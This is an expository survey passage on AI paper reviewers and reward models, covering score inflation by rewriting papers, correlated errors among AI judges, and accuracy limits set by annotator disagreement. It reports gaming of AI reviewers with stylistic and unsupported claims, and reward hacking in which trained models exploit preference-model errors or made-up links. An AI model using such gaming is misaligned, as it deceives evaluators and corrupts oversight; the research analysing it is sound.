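Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without doing any more research. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source text of 60 papers, along with an AI review of each, and asked it to rewrite the papers. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. They call this "paper laundering" because most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding "robust" and "consistent," and many of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the results did not support.

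Some of the increase could reflect clearer writing, which human reviewers might reward too. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI to revise the presentation of papers without changing their results, and human experts preferred the revised version 79 per cent of the time. Asking human reviewers to score the laundered papers would show how much of the 0.45-point increase is specific to AI reviewers.

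Even if human reviewers are as easy to impress as AI reviewers, gaming does more damage when every reviewer is an AI. Baumann and colleagues note that a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, but a single rewriting strategy raised scores from several models.

### Why agreement between AI judges is weak confirmation

AI reviewers agree with one another much more than they agree with people. In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49, but an AI and a human score correlated at only 0.15. They put the correlation between two human reviewers at about 0.14, so a single AI reviewer was about as informative as a single human one.

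The correlation of 0.49 between two AI reviewers' scores is the more worrying figure. If human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.14, the highest correlation any predictor can be expected to reach with one reviewer's scores is √0.14, or 0.37. The AI's scores correlate with a human reviewer's at 0.15, so their correlation with the quality that human reviewers share is 0.15/0.37, or 0.40. If two AI reviewers had only their perception of that quality in common, their scores would correlate at 0.40², or 0.16. Most of their agreement must therefore concern something that human reviewers do not share.

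This affects what happens when a conference adds reviewers. The table below shows how closely a panel's average score would follow human reviewers' shared judgment of quality.

| Number of reviewers | Human panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.57 |

On these figures, an unlimited number of AI reviewers would do about as well as three human reviewers. Human errors cancel out in a large panel, but the errors that AI reviewers share remain in the average no matter how many reviewers are added. The simulation covered only 60 papers, so the numbers are rough. If the true correlation between AI and human scores were 0.25 instead of 0.15, the AI panel's maximum would rise from 0.57 to 0.95. The AI panel is also at a disadvantage because the table measures success by what people agree on. Some of what only the AI reviewers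 agree on could be real merit that people miss.

A study of 1,000 graded essays offers firmer evidence. The best single model that Rangel and Davalos tested on all of them agreed with human grades at 0.604. The median grade from the best three models agreed at 0.594, and the median from the best five at 0.584. Averaging normally helps when judges' errors are independent, but here every model bunched its grades and gave too little credit to long essays. Models from the same family also agreed with one another more (0.630) than models from different families did (0.523).

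AI reviewers' written criticisms overlap too. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers' criticisms of a paper matched about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers, even though the three AI reviewers were models from different companies. One AI reviewer raised 27 per cent of the points a human reviewer had made, and all three together raised 46 per cent. The three would have raised 61 per cent if each had found points independently and every point were equally easy to find.

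A single AI reviewer reduces the variety of a panel's criticisms much less. Its criticisms matched a human reviewer's only about 5 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of them raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI may therefore do little harm, but replacing all three would lose many of the points that people would have made.

Two copies of the same model are an extreme case of judges agreeing because they make the same errors. Suppose a reviewer, human or model, misses a serious flaw in 30 of every 100 flawed papers. A second human reviewer who misses flaws at the same rate, but independently, would catch 21 of those 30, leaving 9 that both missed. A second copy of a model has the same training and tends to miss the same flaws. If it repeats nine out of ten of the first copy's misses, it will catch only 3 of the 30, and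 both copies will wrongly agree that the other 27 papers have no serious flaw.

Agreement between copies of an AI judge is a form of self-consistency. It shows that the verdict does not depend on random variation between runs, but not that another judge would agree. Zhao and colleagues repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with AI reviewers and concluded that their evaluation system was reliable. But the NeurIPS comparison was informative because the committees were made up of different people. Two AI committees built on the same system could agree on every paper even if both favored confident prose.

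A more informative test would be to plant known errors in papers and count how often a second reviewer catches errors the first missed. Conferences could then choose the combination of human and model reviewers whose mistakes overlap least, even if those reviewers agree less often.

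## What limit does human disagreement set for preference learning?

People who compare the same two responses often choose differently, so no reward model can match everyone's choices. If two annotators (people who label data for AI training) agree on 73 per cent of pairs, even the best possible model will match one annotator on only 73 to 84 per cent. This limits the accuracy that a test can measure. A model close to the limit may still rank responses by the standards annotators share better than any single annotator does, and a model that is told which annotator's choice to predict can exceed the limit.

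### Training and testing on pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early group of language models that learned from human preferences. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

The reward model reads a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

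loss = −ln σ(reward of preferred response − reward of rejected response)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the gap between two rewards into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model gives two responses rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap of 0.8 means it predicts that a person will choose the first response with probability 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chooses the first response and 1.17 if they choose the second. When 70 per cent of annotators choose the first response, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The ideal model therefore learns the share of annotators who prefer each response rather than any one person's choice.

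Developers then train a language model to produce responses that earn high rewards. To test the reward model, they usually take pairs of responses it has not seen and count how often it gives the higher reward to the one a person preferred. Guessing would score 50 per cent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the ranking of a "ground truth" reward, but for matters of opinion developers can compare the reward model's rankings only with people's choices.

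### Papers, wines and essays as pairs

The judges in earlier sections gave scores, but we can work out how often they would make the same choice. Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution, and each judge prefers whichever of two randomly chosen items they score higher. Leniency has no effect, because the same judge scores both items. If two judges' scores correlate at *r*, the gaps between their scores for the two items also correlate at *r*, and

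probability that two judges choose alike = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

By the square-root rule, a perfect predictor of shared quality correlates with one judge at √*r*, so

probability that the predictor matches one judge = 1/2 + arcsin(√*r*)/π

| Judging | Correlation between two judges | Two judges choose alike | Perfect predictor matches one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2014 | 0.29 | 59% | 68% |
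| Wine judges, Ashton's average | 0.34 | 61% | 70% |
| Wine example in the first section | 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| ASAP essay markers | 0.75 | 77% | 83% |

An accuracy of 68 per cent would be the best possible for a model of NeurIPS reviewers but poor for a model of essay markers. Essay markers often give two essays the same grade, so the last row shows what would happen if they had to pick the better one.

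These figures are for random pairs. They are lower for pairs that are close in quality, because taste and occasion noise reverse the order more often. In the wine example, if two wines differ by 4 points in shared quality, a perfect predictor matches a judge 92 per cent of the time, and two judges agree 86 per cent of the time. If the wines differ by 1 point, these rates fall to 64 and 54 per cent. Preference datasets often compare two responses from the same language model, and the two may be almost equally good.

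*Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where users compare anonymous models, reports that two experts agreed more often when one model was much weaker. They agreed on 89.8 per cent of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, but on 79.4 per cent of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Careful reading explains only part of the 89.8 per cent. One expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama in 89 per cent of comparisons and the other in 87 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 79 per cent even if one's exceptions were unrelated to the other's.

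Reward models show a similar pattern. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that models with different average accuracies all matched human labels closely on the pairs where the models' confidence was highest. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that accuracy dropped when both responses were good. It suggests three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contained fewer of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores.

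Many datasets leave out the closest pairs. Anthropic's researchers, for example, kept a comparison only if the annotator had expressed more than the weakest available preference. Leaving out close pairs raises both human agreement and model accuracy, so a model with higher accuracy on one dataset isn't necessarily better than a model with lower accuracy on another.

### A limit from agreement alone

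Real opinions may not follow a normal distribution, and many datasets record choices without scores, but the rate of agreement alone is enough to calculate a limit.

For each pair of responses, let *q* be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular one, so *q* is at least a half. A model without information about who will label the pair does best by picking the popular response, which matches a random annotator's choice with probability *q*. Two random annotators agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

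Now let *d* = 2*q* − 1, which is 0 if opinion divides evenly and 1 if it is unanimous. For one pair,

- best accuracy = (1 + *d*)/2
- agreement = (1 + *d*²)/2

If annotators agree on a share *a* of the whole dataset, the average of *d*² is 2*a* − 1. Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than *d*², so the average of *d* is at least 2*a* − 1. The average of *d* also cannot exceed the square root of the average of *d*², because a variance cannot be negative. Putting these two facts into the formula for accuracy gives

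*a* ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2

If annotators agree 73 per cent of the time, the best accuracy a model can reach is between 73 and 84 per cent, depending on how their disagreement is spread across pairs. The upper end, (1 + √0.46)/2, applies if opinion divides 84 to 16 on every pair. The lower end applies if annotators are unanimous about 46 per cent of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, where a model can only guess. Normally distributed scores would give 80 per cent.

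Collecting three labels per pair cannot narrow this range. With two options, three annotators either all agree or split two to one, so how often two agree determines how often all three do. Four labels would help only slightly. Four annotators would all agree about 50 per cent of the time in the 84 per cent case and about 53 per cent in the 73 per cent case, so telling the two cases apart would take several thousand pairs.

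Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive a related limit on annotators' accuracy for tasks where a correct answer exists but nobody has recorded it. Two annotators who are both right must agree. So if one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the average annotator's accuracy is at most about the square root of the agreement rate. If annotators agree 73 per cent of the time, the limit is about 85 per cent.

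They also show that a model's agreement with the annotators' combined label is a minimum for its true accuracy, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. If the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. By this test, they judge that some models had probably already surpassed people at classifying sentiment and drawing inferences from text. The assumption about mistakes may not hold for a model that has learned the annotators' common errors, because it will repeat them.

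### How often do annotators agree?

The people who labelled training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. To test whether reward models would work for new people, the researchers divided the training labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models matched labellers in the four training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those in the fifth group 69.6 per cent.

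The models therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would. But with labellers agreeing 72.6 per cent of the time, the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from 72.6 to 84 per cent, depending on how disagreement was spread across the pairs. A better model could have gained almost nothing if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, but more than 11 points if every pair had the same majority of about 84 per cent.

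In Anthropic's 2022 data, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent of pairs of responses. The researchers had chosen workers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement, and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest preference model (or reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although the last stage of its training used only crowdworkers' choices. We would expect this if the model had averaged out some of the noise in those choices.

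*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that, when neither judge called a tie, two people agreed on 81 per cent of comparisons and GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85 per cent. GPT-4's figure is possible, since the upper limit for a model would be 89 per cent, but leaving out ties favours GPT-4. Doing so removed 42 per cent of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person and 34 per cent of those between two people, and the extra ones were probably between answers of similar quality. With ties included, two people agreed on 63 per cent and GPT-4 agreed with a person on 60 per cent.

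More recent datasets have similar levels of agreement, even for expert tasks and creative writing. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions. People labelled 5 per cent of the pairs again without seeing the first label, and agreement was around 80 per cent, with a margin of error of 10 points either way because the sample was only about 67 pairs. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, and agreement between any two of them ranged from 76.8 to 84.8 per cent, with an average of about 81.

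| Dataset | Agreement | Best possible accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 73% and 84% |
| InstructGPT, other labellers | 77.3% | 77% and 87% |
| MT-Bench, without ties | 81% | 81% and 89% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | about 80% | 80% and 89% |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL*, stories | about 81% | 81% and 89% |

It would be surprising if people agreed more about stories than about ordinary instructions. Higher agreement about stories may be due to each pair containing one story from a newly trained model and one from a small baseline model. If each annotator preferred the new model's story 80 per cent of the time, two annotators would agree on 68 per cent of pairs by chance. Annotators would probably agree less if both stories came from the same model.

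Clearer instructions can raise the limit. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three experts judge whether responses to questions about images were correct. Better instructions raised the rate at which all three agreed from 61 to 75 per cent. For yes-or-no judgments, this means agreement between pairs of experts rose from 74 to 83 per cent. As with essay rubrics, this gain is useful only if the instructions describe what the developers want.

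Many reports give a model's accuracy without saying how often people agreed with each other. In *DualEval* (2026), a reward model picked the response that people preferred 87.5 per cent of the time for mathematics, 73.9 per cent for coding and 74.2 per cent for general prompts. People may agree more about mathematics, or the model may be better at it. A second reward model scored 57.3 per cent on the same coding pairs. Human disagreement cannot explain that low score, because the first model did better on the same pairs.

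### Is low accuracy on creative writing due to disagreement?

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The dataset excludes texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with very different lengths, so models could not rely on these clues. Three trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair was kept only if at least two of them preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

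Four standard reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy, close to guessing. Another model, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8 per cent on the English pairs. The best possible accuracy must therefore be at least about that high, so disagreement among annotators does not explain the low scores.

The evidence that reasoning makes the difference is weaker. Three models wrote out their reasoning, and the other two scored between 50 and 63 per cent. One of the standard models scored 62.6 per cent in English, well above chance. Two of the others have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

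*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better. It leaves out pairs with similar numbers of votes, and the more popular story is always the newer one, so it hasn't simply had more time to collect votes. Reward models trained on 43,827 such pairs chose the more popular story in 78 per cent of new pairs, but in only 72 per cent when they wrote out their reasoning first. The best model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73 per cent. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7 per cent, apparently on the same test.

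Each label here combines the votes of at least ten readers, so the limit for one annotator does not apply. If readers voted independently, the combined label would be much less noisy than one person's choice, and the limit would be higher. If early votes influenced later ones, a story's success would depend partly on luck, which more votes would not remove.

### Scientists' ratings of hypotheses

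Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, trained reward models on expert opinion. Language models proposed hypotheses based on the puzzles in scientists' own recent papers, and 5,259 scientists rated up to five each for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Bao, Wu and colleagues then paired the hypotheses each scientist had rated and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict which one in each pair the scientist had rated higher.

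| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Three leading general reward models, all fields | 47–51% | 50–53% | 51–55% |

For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated how often conference reviewers agree, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took two papers from the same conference and checked whether, for example, the papers' first-listed reviewers ranked them in the same order as their second-listed reviewers. Reviewers agreed 61.0 per cent of the time, and Bao and colleagues conclude that their models exceed this level.

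The 61.0 per cent comes from a different task, so it doesn't measure how often scientists would agree about these hypotheses. If scores are normally distributed, it implies a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers, which is similar to earlier estimates for NeurIPS and for journals. A perfect predictor of the quality that reviewers agree on would then match one reviewer on about 70 per cent of pairs. If scientists disagreed about hypotheses to the same extent, the new models would be close to this limit in some cases, but nobody has measured that disagreement.

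Leniency also affects the comparison, because different reviewers usually scored the two papers in a pair, while one scientist rated both hypotheses. This lowers the reviewers' agreement, but only slightly. If leniency varied as much as in the 2014 NeurIPS reviews, removing it would raise agreement from 61 to about 62 per cent. The scientists were probably at a disadvantage too, because Bao and colleagues used only hypotheses that were next to each other in a scientist's ranking, which should be harder to order than random pairs.

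A more important difference is that the model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, whereas a second reviewer has no such information about the first. Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable and less novel, so a model could do well partly by measuring this resemblance rather than judging the idea's quality. A fair test would ask another scientist in the same field to rate the same hypotheses, which would show the limit for a model of shared quality. It would also ask the original scientist to rate them again some weeks later, which would show the limit for a model of that scientist.

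### Learning from noisy labels

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on how well a machine can do. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) had proposed that it approximately is.

In their simplest simulation, each item has a value *x*, and an annotator labels it "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A model fitted to the training labels agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, the upper limit from the previous formula is the square root of the annotators' kappa, so the model came fairly close to its limit of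 0.40.

Like a good essay grader, the model predicted what most annotators would say without reproducing the noise in individual labels. In further simulations, it often beat human agreement, even when one annotator said "yes" more readily than the other. But it could fall below human agreement when the annotators also used a second variable that was missing from the model's input.

A reward model can be better than its measured accuracy suggests. Suppose judges' scores correlate at 0.50 and a reward model matches one judge on 70 per cent of random pairs. If scores are normally distributed, the model's scores correlate at 0.59 with that judge's. Dividing by √0.50, the correlation between one judge's scores and the quality all judges perceive in common, gives the model a correlation of 0.83 with this shared quality. The model would then order 81 per cent of pairs correctly by shared quality,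 compared with 75 per cent for a single judge.

Averaging out annotators' errors requires many labels with independent errors and a model that can detect whatever the annotators are responding to. Averaging cannot remove an error that most annotators make. For example, Anthropic's researchers noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to reward made-up links but still score well on a test that used the same crowdworkers.

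The reward model also has to stay accurate for the responses that a language model produces after training on its rewards. Anthropic's researchers tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained a language model to get high scores from the first preference model and used the second to score the same responses. The two sets of scores were similar early in training, but later the first model's scores were higher because the language model's responses exploited that model's errors. Such responses may be too rare in a test set to have much effect on measured accuracy.

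Human disagreement also makes it hard to tell which of two good models is better. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) estimated the highest score that a dataset can support at a given level of agreement, and concluded that one popular dataset for detecting controversial topics could no longer be used to distinguish between leading methods. Using several annotators per test pair can solve this problem, but only if most pairs have a clear majority. If annotators agreed 73 per cent of the time and split 84 to 16 on every pair, taking the majority of three would raise the best possible accuracy from 84 to 93 per cent. If they had the same overall agreement but were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 73 per cent however many annotators voted.

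### One average or a model of each person?

Suppose 70 per cent of people always prefer a short answer and 30 per cent always prefer a detailed one. A reward model trained on their choices gives the short answer a reward 0.85 higher. A language model trained to maximise that reward will write short answers for everyone, including the 30 per cent who always prefer detailed ones.

Suppose instead that everybody chooses the short answer 70 per cent of the time, depending on their mood. The training data would look the same, with annotators agreeing 58 per cent of the time in both cases, but the second population has no minority with different tastes. The two cases can be distinguished only by having the same people judge the same pair again. All of them would repeat their choice in the first case, and 58 per cent would in the second.

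*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets in which several people labelled each pair to train reward models that predict both the average opinion of a response and how much opinions vary. A developer could use these predictions to identify responses that divide opinion, but not to tell whether the division comes from lasting tastes or from noise. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues propose a method that separates stable opinions from noise by estimating how consistent each annotator is. This requires some evidence of how often people give the same judgment again, which most preference datasets lack.

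If tastes are stable, a model of each person can exceed the accuracy limit for a single model of average opinion. Ashton's averages for wine judges imply that a perfect model of shared quality would agree with a judge on 70 per cent of random pairs of wines, and a perfect model of that judge's lasting opinions would agree on 75 per cent. In the one study that measured consensus and self-consistency in the same judges, the figures would be 72 and 83 per cent. Personal models would improve accuracy much more in that study because taste caused a larger share of the disagreement.

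Some evidence suggests that models already learn the habits of particular annotators. The blog post *Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022) describes an experiment in which telling a model who had labelled each item improved its predictions. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) argues that a model for detecting abnormal brain recordings could exceed the usual agreement between experts because one team had labelled all the data. Learning annotators' habits could also explain the 2.8-point drop in accuracy when the InstructGPT reward models were tested on new labellers.

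Even a reward model trained to predict average preferences may reflect the preferences of only a few people. In Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data from one of its two sources of workers. If those 20 had shared an unusual taste, the model would have learned to reward it as if most people shared it.

Modelling smaller groups requires enough data from each. Bao and colleagues compared reward models for separate scientific fields with one general model. The biology model did better than the general one on all three ratings, by 3 to 6 points, and biology supplied most of the papers. The chemistry model did worse than the general one, by 3 to 12 points, and chemistry supplied only 3 per cent of the papers. A model of one person would have far less data, so a developer would probably need to start from a general model and adjust it as that person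 makes choices.

A personal model also learns a person's biases along with their tastes. The scientists who favoured hypotheses like their own may have been right about which were likely to be true, or they may have found familiar ideas more convincing. Either way, a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would keep recommending familiar ideas. This is harmless when choosing a wine but could lead to a poor choice of experiment.

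Whether to use one average therefore depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. Annotators can extend the developers' judgment to more examples than the developers could label themselves, in which case an annotator who disagrees with the developers has made a mistake. They can provide evidence about a question that has an answer, in which case averaging is reasonable if their errors are independent. Or they can exercise authority over how a system should behave, as representatives of the public. A 30 per cent minority then has a claim to be heard even though its votes lower the model's measured accuracy, and developers would have to choose annotators who represent the public.

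### Checking the answer instead

Some tasks don't need opinions because someone can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, contains many pairs in which one response has a definite error. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) asked three doctoral students to label 50 of the pairs that leading models most often got wrong. Their majority choice matched the official label 98 per cent of the time, so human disagreement sets hardly any limit on that test, even for its hardest pairs.

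Checking facts can also correct errors that averaging would preserve. Users agree with experts less often than experts agree with one another, and *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of this gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If most users miss the same error, more votes increase confidence in the wrong label, but looking up the fact corrects it.

A check is only useful if it covers what people care about. A program can pass its tests and still be hard for another programmer to understand, and a legal answer can cite the right law but explain it badly. Outcomes that take years to appear, such as a paper's citations, may measure something other than quality. Most creative writing has no comparable outcome to check.

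When a check covers part of a task, developers can use it for that part and ask people to judge the rest. Annotators would then mostly compare responses that had both passed the check. These pairs would be closer in quality, so annotators would agree less often, and the reward model's measured accuracy would fall even if the whole system had improved.
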